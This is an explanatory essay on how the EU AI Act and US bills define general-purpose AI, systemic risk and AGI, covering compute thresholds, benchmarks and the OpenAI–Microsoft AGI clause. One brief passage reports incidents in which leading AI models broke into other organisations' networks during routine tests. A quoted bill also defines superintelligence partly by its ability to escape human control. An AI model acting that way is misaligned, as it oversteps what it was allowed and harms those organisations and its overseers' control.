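# General-purpose AI and systemic risk as regulatory categories

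## What a legal category has to do

General-purpose AI and systemic risk are legal categories in the European Union's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act). A general-purpose AI model is, roughly, one that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Systemic risk covers the large-scale dangers from the most capable of these models. Some American states have passed laws with comparable categories, the "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk". European and American lawmakers have mostly kept the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) out of these laws. AGI generally means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, but there is no agreed definition or test for it.

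Suppose a Canadian company has just trained a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The company wants to sell access to the model in Europe next month, and it asks its lawyer whether the AI Act applies to the model today. The lawyer needs questions she can answer from the company's own records, because she can't wait to see whether the model turns out to be harmful.

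According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must meet the duties for general-purpose models if its model belongs to that category, it is the model's provider, and it places the model on the EU market. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under its own name. The duties apply even if the company is based in Canada. A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, whether customers download it, reach it over the internet or use it inside an app, and whether or not they pay. For this company, most of the duties would therefore start when it launches the model in the EU, not when training ends.

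### Trigger, proxy and presumption

A trigger is the fact that makes a legal duty apply. The duty is what the company must then do, such as write technical documentation or test a model for dangers. In a rule that compensates victims, the trigger can be the harm itself, and a court determines afterwards who caused it. Rules for the most capable AI models are largely preventive. They require developers to look for dangers before anyone is harmed, so harm cannot be the trigger. The trigger must be something that can be checked while there is still time to act.

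Speed limits solve the same problem. Legislators want to prevent dangerous driving, but danger depends on the driver, the weather, the traffic and the brakes, and no instrument measures all of that before a crash. Speed is easy to measure, and a driver's dashboard and a police officer's radar gun show nearly the same number. Speed is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something legislators care about but cannot measure directly.

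For AI models, the main proxy is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single calculation such as multiplying two decimal numbers. This total differs from the operations per second that chip makers advertise, which measure a chip's speed. The totals are so large that they are written as powers of ten, and raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computation.

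The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a formula that the Canadian company could use. For many large language models, training compute is approximately

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The company's model comes to 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Another method starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their top speed and by the share of that speed they reached on average. In the Commission's own example, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second. At half of that speed, the total is about 10^23 FLOP.

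The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The company's model is far above that threshold but below 10^25 FLOP, where the Act's stricter duties normally begin. The company should keep tracking its training compute, because any further training it does on the model adds to the total.

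The two thresholds have different legal force. The lower one is what the Commission calls an indicative criterion, and it comes from guidelines that do not bind companies. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. The higher one is in the Act itself and creates a presumption, which means the law treats a model above 10^25 FLOP as among the most advanced unless its developer shows otherwise. The developer has to provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. This burden falls on the developer for a practical reason, which is that it has the model, the test results and the training records, while the regulator starts with none of them.

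Another advantage of compute is that developers can estimate it before training begins, because they plan large runs and reserve the chips in advance. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the higher threshold, and it can learn this before training is complete. If the Canadian company had planned a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for the European market, its lawyer's question on the last day of training would have come too late to meet that deadline.

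### Two kinds of error

Any legal category that uses a proxy as its trigger will include some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. For example, a driver slightly above the speed limit on an empty motorway may endanger nobody, while an exhausted driver well within it may kill someone.

A numerical test for general-purpose AI can misclassify models in both directions. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but only transcribes speech. It passes the test because it produces text and its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission does not count it as general-purpose because it does a single narrow job. A developer might also get broad abilities out of a small model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, and the Commission would count that model as general-purpose. The Commission expects both cases to be exceptional.

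When a category covers a harmless model, its developer pays for paperwork and tests that protect nobody, and a small firm may decide that the product is not worth launching. When the category misses a dangerous model, the developer has no duty under that category to look for the danger. Raising a numerical threshold spares more harmless models but misses more dangerous ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Examining every model individually could reduce both errors, but it takes time and expertise, and a company would not know whether its model was covered until the examination was over. The Commission deliberately chose the simpler method, a numerical threshold. It describes training compute as "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but argues that many firms must classify their own models and need conditions that are easy to check.

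How much of each error is tolerable depends on what the category is for. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook from the policy organisation Aspen Digital, starts from the premise that AI has no single correct definition and treats each legal definition as a choice that depends on its context. One of its American examples is a 2018 defence law in which Congress gave five alternative descriptions of AI, wide enough to cover nearly any intelligent system. This breadth suited the Department of Defense, which needed a shared vocabulary for planning and budgets, and including a harmless program did little harm. Another example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, which singled out "dual-use foundation models", large models that could seriously help with weapons or cyberattacks or could evade human control. That narrow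 category suited an order that required reports on national security risks, but it would have been useless for a law on discrimination at work, where a small and simple program can do the damage.

Regulators face a real dilemma between spending a little to deal with most of the foreseeable risks and spending far more to reach the unusual ones. Stan Adams, who wrote the handbook's chapter on the Commission's guidelines, asks whether 80 per cent is good enough, using the number as a figure of speech and not a measured success rate. He considers the Commission's gamble on compute understandable, and adds that the Commission can revise guidelines much more easily than the EU can amend a law. That flexibility leaves companies with less certainty, and Adams doubts that the revisions will keep pace with the technology anyway.

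Legislators also keep a separate offence of dangerous driving for cases that the speed limit misses. The AI Act has a similar safeguard called designation, which lets the Commission place a particular model under the stricter duties even though its training compute is below the threshold. The comparison with speed is weaker in another respect, because speed does some of the damage in a crash and the physics of a collision at a given speed does not change. Compute contributes to harm only indirectly, as one ingredient of a capable model, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. A compute threshold that fits well one year can fit badly a few years later, which is why the Commission has the power to change it.

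### Models and systems

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained component, a large set of numbers with the software to run them, that turns an input into an output. A system is a usable product built around one or more models. A chatbot, for example, is a system that combines a language model with a screen to type into, a store of past conversations and perhaps a web search tool. The European Commission applies the distinction to AI agents, a loose term for software that carries out tasks with some independence. A typical agent contains a general-purpose model and is also a system, because it has an interface, so the rules for both models and systems apply.

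The AI Act gives the makers of models and the makers of systems separate duties, so the border between the two matters. That border is less clear than the legal text suggests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the word "model", which originally meant a representation of something in the outside world. A modern language model is not obviously a representation of anything.

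Suppose a Danish firm pays for access to the Canadian company's model and builds a tool that sorts job applications. The Canadian company is the provider of the model, and the Danish firm is the provider of the system. The tool's effect on applicants depends partly on choices the Danish firm makes, such as which applications the tool rejects. It also depends on properties of the model that the Danish firm doesn't control and may not know about, such as what the model learned from its training data. The Act therefore requires the model's provider to give firms that build on the model information about its capabilities and limits. A flaw in one popular model can also appear in hundreds of products, which is a large part of the case for placing some duties on the model's provider.

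### The AI Act's structure and timetable

Most of the AI Act concerns AI systems and sorts them by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The second covers high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets a loan. The third covers limited-risk systems, which are subject to transparency requirements, such as the rule that a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. The fourth covers all other systems, which pose minimal or no risk.

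This scheme works when a product has an identifiable purpose, but it works badly for a general-purpose model, which one customer may use to sort job applications and another to write birthday cards. The Act covers these models separately, in Chapter V, and divides them into two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models in the upper tier, those with systemic risk, must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A model enters the upper tier either through its capabilities, which the law presumes are high enough if training used more than 10^25 FLOP, or through designation. The AI Office, part of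 the Commission, supervises both tiers.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the dates on which the duties in Chapter V take effect. Providers that place a new model on the market have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027. The Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to fine, began on 2 August 2026. In the year before that, the Commission could not fine providers for breaking the law, but it could already designate models and rule on providers' arguments against classification. If the Canadian company launches its model after August 2026, the duties and the possibility of a fine both apply from the first day.

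High-risk systems follow a later timetable. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators postponed the rules because the technical standards that companies needed were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise those companies. Chapter V depended less on standards and national authorities, because the Commission supervises the models itself and providers can show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice until standards exist.

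The Omnibus did not change Article 51, which sorts general-purpose models into the two tiers, or the dates for the model duties. It did change who supervises some of the products built on those models. With certain exceptions, the AI Office now has sole authority over a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. If the Canadian company released its own chatbot in Europe, it would normally answer to the AI Office for the chatbot as well as the model. The Danish firm, which builds on another company's model, would normally remain under its national authority.

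## Why AGI is hard to use as a legal trigger

The Canadian company's lawyer could use training records and a launch plan to work out which of the AI Act's duties applied. If those duties had depended on whether the model was AGI, she would have had to decide something the company's own engineers might have disagreed about.

The argument against using AGI as a trigger has four premises:

1. A preventive rule needs a trigger that people can check in advance.
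2. AGI has no agreed definition or test.
3. Systems that fall short of AGI can do serious harm.
4. Legislators who write AGI into law commit themselves to a disputed forecast.

The second premise has the most evidence behind it, and the fourth is the weakest.

### Checking in advance

*Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review published by the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and discusses what makes a definition usable in law. One proposed criterion is "ex ante clarity", which means that people should be able to tell whether a model meets the definition before its developer releases it, and ideally before the developer builds it.

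A lawyer applied the same idea to campaigns for an international ban on AGI in a 2025 blog post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. Some campaigners, she writes, define AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. If the outcome defines the banned thing, nobody can apply the ban until the outcome has happened, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to enforce it. Other laws don't wait for the harm. Under European data protection law, regulators can fine a company for poor security even if no one has broken in. Her model for AI is nuclear arms control, which relies on measurable quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. (Inspectors and export licensing officials use these numbers as guides, so they are not bans in themselves, but officials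 can check them before anyone builds a bomb.)

A commenter objected that most proposed bans are already based on training compute or the number of chips a company owns. The lawyer agreed that her claim was too broad and said she had mainly meant the language of advocacy groups.

Her argument works against definitions of AGI based on outcomes, but it doesn't rule out one based on capabilities, because an evaluator could test a model after training and before release. Capability definitions have a smaller timing problem, because a developer cannot be sure before training whether the finished model will meet the definition. This matters for any duty that should apply during training, such as protecting the model against theft.

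### What a regulator would have to measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. To apply this definition, a regulator would need a list of economically valuable work and a rule for measuring "most", which could mean most occupations, hours worked or wages earned. It would also need human results for comparison and a way to judge whether the system worked autonomously. Tests of workplace tasks cover part of this. For example, one version of the GDPval benchmark covers only 44 occupations.

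Some economic definitions of AGI are simpler to apply but would trigger a law late. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Auditors can check profits, but only after the company has sold the system long enough to earn them. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) gives two more definitions from company executives. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI suggests that AGI is any system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. A good trading program might meet Suleyman's definition without coming near Amodei's.

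Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. As summarised in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. On this scale, the general systems of 2024 had reached only the lowest level, "Emerging".

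A regulator using this scale would have to choose the tasks, recruit skilled adults for each one and test them under the same conditions as the machine. The test could take place before release because, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*, the framework counts a system as AGI once it shows that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone has put it to use. Deciding where "general" begins is harder. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that the researchers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticise the framework for treating systems as either narrow or general and propose five degrees of generality instead.

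Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more optimistic about the framework when it appeared. In his newsletter, Import AI (2023), he suggested that people who need to define AGI in policy could simply point to it, because it uses human performance as its baseline, and that can be measured. More than two years later, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that existing tests still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. It says these gaps make it harder for policymakers to design effective rules.

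The most detailed attempt at a test comes from Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. On their definition, a system is AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities on which many intelligence tests are based, and take ten abilities from it:

- general knowledge
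- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- vision
- hearing
- speed

Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a system that scores 100 per cent is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. The mathematics score rose from 4 points to the full 10. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, because they could not keep learning from experience.

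This is much closer to something a regulator could use, but the total still depends on people's judgement. Evaluators grade the system by hand against descriptions of tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could arrive at different scores. They also describe the equal weights as one reasonable choice among many. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) shows how much the method of averaging matters. GPT-4 had full marks in four of the five parts of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture, so its ordinary average is 80 out of 100. The paper instead uses a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so one very low score greatly reduces the result. By that method GPT-4 gets 6.3.

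Both ways of averaging are reasonable. The ordinary average suits someone who wants to know how much a system can do, while the geometric mean suits someone who thinks a single serious gap makes it unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 per cent in total and still be badly impaired if it had no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. That is good advice for researchers, but a law that uses AGI as a trigger needs a yes-or-no test.

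Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared how different definitions handle the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. A definition based on task performance could support the claim, but definitions based on psychological testing, levels of capability or how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. An economic definition left the question open because there was no evidence about how much labour the systems could replace. He chose and scored the definitions himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the comparison is an illustration rather than an independent test. His explanation, that the definitions disagree because they measure different things, is convincing. Better evidence about what AI systems can do will therefore not necessarily make them agree. Somebody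 has to choose a definition, and he argues that a public standard should also settle who may certify a system and who may later revise the definition.

### One model with two scores

A case from September 2026 shows that the problem remains even when everyone uses the same test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal by exploring. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It tested about 500 members of the public and reports that humans can solve all the games.

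ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main scores for Astra, 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes the state of the game to the model, sends back the model's moves, and determines what the model can remember from one move to the next. The Standard harness works the same way for every developer, and with it Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter used features that OpenAI had designed for its own models. These preserved the model's internal reasoning between moves and condensed older material when the record became too long.

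| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts. It made a large difference with the Standard harness and very little with the adapter. The adapter's best run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness.

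If a law had defined AGI as a score of at least 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would have qualified with one harness but not with the other, even though the trained model was the same. To avoid this, legislators would have to specify the harness, the effort setting and perhaps a spending limit. They would also have to decide whether the law covers the model alone or the model together with the software around it, so the difficulty of distinguishing models from systems arises here too.

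Both harnesses are defensible. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms, and it expects a future AGI to be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows what the model can do with the tools its developer built for it, which may be closer to what customers receive. ARC Prize and OpenAI had already disagreed about this in July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent in the official setup, while OpenAI reported 38.3 per cent with two settings turned on. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but software custom-made for the benchmark is not. He accepted that developers would use different settings, as long as they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

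According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, news coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW had made the same comparison itself.

ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the benchmark, it had said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it noted that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agreed that the score was impressive but did not prove AGI, and he expected the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks. The score is also weak evidence of whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes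 that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, the benchmark of workplace tasks.

Tests like this also become outdated quickly. In July the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 30.2 per cent, and ARC Prize was already planning the next generation of the benchmark when it published Astra's results. If a bill drafted that summer had used ARC-AGI-3 as a legal trigger, legislators might have had to amend it before passing it.

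### Harm from systems that fall short of AGI

Even with a perfect test for AGI, a regulator would not know which systems are dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues define several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. These include "Pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which can plan and carry out complex attacks on power grids, financial systems or defence networks. A model could be extremely good at virology and still fail their test for AGI because it cannot judge music or move a mouse pointer quickly.

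Some less extreme harm has already happened. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes a series of incidents in which leading AI models went beyond what their developers had expected and broke into other organisations' networks during routine tests. These incidents came before the launch of Astra, which ARC Prize also would not call AGI. A regulator whose powers began with AGI would have had no basis to act on them.

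A system can also meet a definition of AGI without being dangerous. Having the abilities of one well-educated adult does not by itself make a system dangerous, since most well-educated adults are not dangerous. The danger would depend on what the system can access, how many copies are running and what people use it for.

This premise makes AGI a poor choice as the only trigger, but it could still be useful as an additional one, because a law could regulate dangerous capabilities now and add stricter duties for AGI later. That would make most sense if risk rose sharply when a system became AGI, which some specialists doubt. One specialist quoted in *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is wary of language that suggests a single threshold where the risks become catastrophic.

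### Disputed forecasts

Forecasts of AGI disagree by decades, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecast | What it counts as the milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers in 2023, cited by Aguilera Briones | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Full automation of human labour | 50% chance by 2116 |
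| Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025 | A score of 100% on their ten abilities | Unlikely within a year |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, September 2026, quoted by Live Science | No definition in his statement | Probably about now, perhaps with Astra |

The first two rows come from one survey. The researchers' median dates for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they could take over every job, were 69 years apart, though the first might seem to imply the second. The wording of the question evidently changed the answer a great deal. The survey is also three years old, and the respondents had not seen the models that followed. Salvaggio cites another survey, which asked about methods rather than dates, in which 76 per cent of 475 researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That survey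 came out in March 2025, so it does not reflect the results of 2026 either.

Forecasts of AGI are in dispute, but a law can mention AGI without picking one of them. A legislator can require developers to do certain things if their models meet a certain definition, just as a city can set fire rules for buildings over 300 metres without predicting that anyone will build one. If AGI never arrives, such a rule would impose very little burden.

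Forecasts matter more for decisions that depend on timing, such as how much to spend on preparing or whether to delay other rules. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* points out that the mere impression that AGI is speculative can also hold back legislation. It warns of the opposite effect too, in which frequent talk of AGI makes it sound inevitable and draws attention away from whether anyone should build it. These political reasons to be careful with the word are weaker than the problem of measurement.

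### Why others say "general-purpose AI"

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also uses the term general-purpose AI. Work on it began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. It describes general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and distinguishes this from AGI, a potential future AI that would equal or surpass humans on all or almost all cognitive tasks. General-purpose AI is the less demanding category, and existing systems already qualify. The term suits a review of scientific evidence because there is far more evidence about existing systems than about hypothetical ones. Bengio doesn't object to defining AGI, and he co-authored *A Definition of AGI*.

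The post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* gives other reasons to prefer "general-purpose AI": it sounds less like science fiction, has weaker associations with particular companies, and sets a lower bar, so it covers both GPT-4 and any future AGI. A comment below the post quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who regretted the company's emphasis on AGI. He called the term confusing because it stresses generality, when people who use it also want human-level competence. He said GPT-3 was already general, but nobody felt comfortable calling it AGI.

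European legislators did not give these reasons for leaving AGI out of the AI Act. The Act's introductory recitals say that general-purpose AI models need a clear definition for legal certainty. That reason and the Commission's wish for easily checked conditions both fit the argument against AGI as a trigger, but neither is about AGI. The claim that legislators considered the term and rejected it as too vague or speculative is an inference.

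### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the term can reply that laws often define vague words. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* notes that "the environment" and "energy" also have unclear boundaries, yet environmental and energy policy are not meaningless. A statute could likewise define AGI. One starting point is *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues that humanity should not build AGI and describes the dangerous kind of AI as a combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence.

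This reply is right that vagueness is no permanent obstacle. But environmental laws usually set limits on particular pollutants, which inspectors measure, rather than imposing duties on companies whenever they affect "the environment". A law on AGI could likewise use the word in its title but apply only when a measurable trigger in its text is met. Under the definition in *Keep the Future Human*, a regulator would still have to decide how to measure three properties and how much of each is "high". If a statute left "AGI" undefined, courts in many countries would turn to its ordinary meaning, which may differ from what experts mean by it.

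Precise wording can also fail to capture what a law is meant to regulate. A commenter on the lawyer's post cited the former American ban on assault weapons, which listed models and features in detail. The commenter argued that many of these features had little to do with how deadly a gun was. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* gives an older example. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed a system that would send them through space without completing an orbit.

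A second reply is that the substitutes for AGI are also vague. "Frontier AI" refers to the most advanced models at a given time, so its meaning changes with every major release, and "advanced AI" means little without a stated threshold. Tests for dangerous capabilities can have the same problem as ARC-AGI-3, since a model may look harmless with one harness and dangerous with another. Even the triggers the lawyer prefers, such as the ability to replicate autonomously or to deceive systematically, would need careful tests.

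This reply is a strong objection to any trigger that depends on testing. It is a weaker objection to training compute, which developers can calculate without agreeing on what intelligence is. Numerical limits do become outdated, however. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers above a set speed, and officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. Still, everyone could tell which computers exceeded the threshold, even when it was set at the wrong level. With AGI, people would also disagree about whether a system had met the threshold.

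Several leading companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. The third reply is that if laws and official reports avoid the word, citizens may not realise that this is the goal and may never get to say whether they want it. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* considers this awareness a real advantage of using the term, even for people who doubt that the companies will succeed, because it would let the public hold them to account for their stated goal.

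A law can cover AGI without naming it. The AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models has no upper limit on capability, so it would include a model that amounted to AGI if its developer placed it on the EU market. The greater risk is that the Act's duties will be too weak for such a model, because legislators designed them with much less capable models in mind. A few contracts and bills already name AGI. Some of the people who want it named in law want a government to be able to stop a company from building it, which goes much further than requiring documentation and testing.

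## Contracts, bills and accords that do name AGI or superintelligence

Some contracts, bills and political agreements name AGI or superintelligence, a term that usually means AI far more capable than any human. A clause about AGI in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had large financial consequences until the companies apparently dropped it in 2026. In American public documents, the two terms appear mostly in instructions to study the subject and in voluntary commitments. The clearest exception is a September 2026 bill that would make developing superintelligence a crime, but it is unlikely to pass Congress.

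### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights to OpenAI's technology only up to the point of AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI in almost the same way as OpenAI's charter, in terms of economically valuable work. OpenAI's public announcement of the deal instead described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A system could do most office jobs better than the people who now hold them and still not meet this description.

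VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* reports that the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover the resulting system. This was risky for Microsoft, because OpenAI's board could limit Microsoft's rights by declaring that AGI had arrived.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly gave Microsoft more protection. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. The $100 billion definition of AGI therefore came from what OpenAI might owe its investors, not from any measure of a system's intelligence. Because the reported wording referred to the ability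 to generate profits, someone would have had to forecast them unless the companies waited until they were earned.

In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Edwards (2025) pointed out in *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Adding a panel stops OpenAI from being the sole judge of its own claim, but it doesn't settle how to measure "most economically valuable work".

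The October agreement also contained a compute threshold. Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI on its own, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power. The announcement gave no numbers and said only that the limits were well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The companies made some of their rights end when AGI was reached, but they based the restriction on Microsoft during development on computing power, which engineers can calculate.

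In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they announced another agreement, whose terms no longer depend on AGI (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
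| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's licence to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's use of other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI for products offered through its programming interface | Allowed for all products |

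The April announcement doesn't mention AGI. It says that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison interprets as the end of the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. The full contract could still mention AGI, but the payments and the main licence now have fixed end dates.

About five months after the change, Greg Brockman said that AGI was probably arriving. If the October terms had still applied, a formal declaration from OpenAI would have gone to the panel, whose decision could have ended the payments to Microsoft.

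The clause's history supports the argument against AGI as a legal trigger, though it doesn't prove it. OpenAI and Microsoft, both with excellent lawyers, tried a definition based on human work, reportedly tried one based on profit, added a panel, and then tied the main consequences to dates instead. They may have had other reasons, since OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through other cloud companies and Microsoft stressed that the new terms were more predictable. The clause also lasted for nearly seven years without either company having to show that it could work. Private parties can live with an unclear term because they can renegotiate it whenever it becomes inconvenient, but a regulator can't renegotiate a statute with each company it covers.

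### Bills and laws that order a study

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill in September 2025 that defines "artificial superintelligence". Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an AI would count as superintelligence if it had all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

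- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify its own functions in ways that might plausibly let it escape human control.

Despite the name, an AI would only have to be as smart as people to meet this definition. The second characteristic alone is close to what most people mean by AGI. The third would be difficult to test, since an evaluator would have to decide what a system might do and whether it could plausibly get around its overseers.

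A company could find out whether the bill applied to it without answering any of these questions, because the bill's duties cover developers of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (another name for parameters) on request. They could not release a system unless they complied, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The Canadian company's model used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the threshold, so the company would have no duties under the bill for that model.

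Superintelligence appears only in the programme's research tasks. The department would help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and propose options for government oversight, including nationalisation, if superintelligence seemed likely. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Energy would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system. The secretary would therefore make the first judgement about whether superintelligence was near, but that judgement could not restrict a company unless Congress passed another law.

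A June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill after the Senate referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced.

Congress named AGI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. The Act requires the Department of Defense to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose tasks include preparing policy for systems that approach or achieve AGI. This provision binds the department but creates no new duty for companies that build such systems.

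An uncertain definition does little harm in a study mandate. If the committee studies a system that turns out to fall short of AGI, it has wasted some time, and its members can explain in their report how they understood the term. But a company facing a fine of $1 million a day needs to know beforehand what the term means.

### "Super intelligence" as a new name for AI

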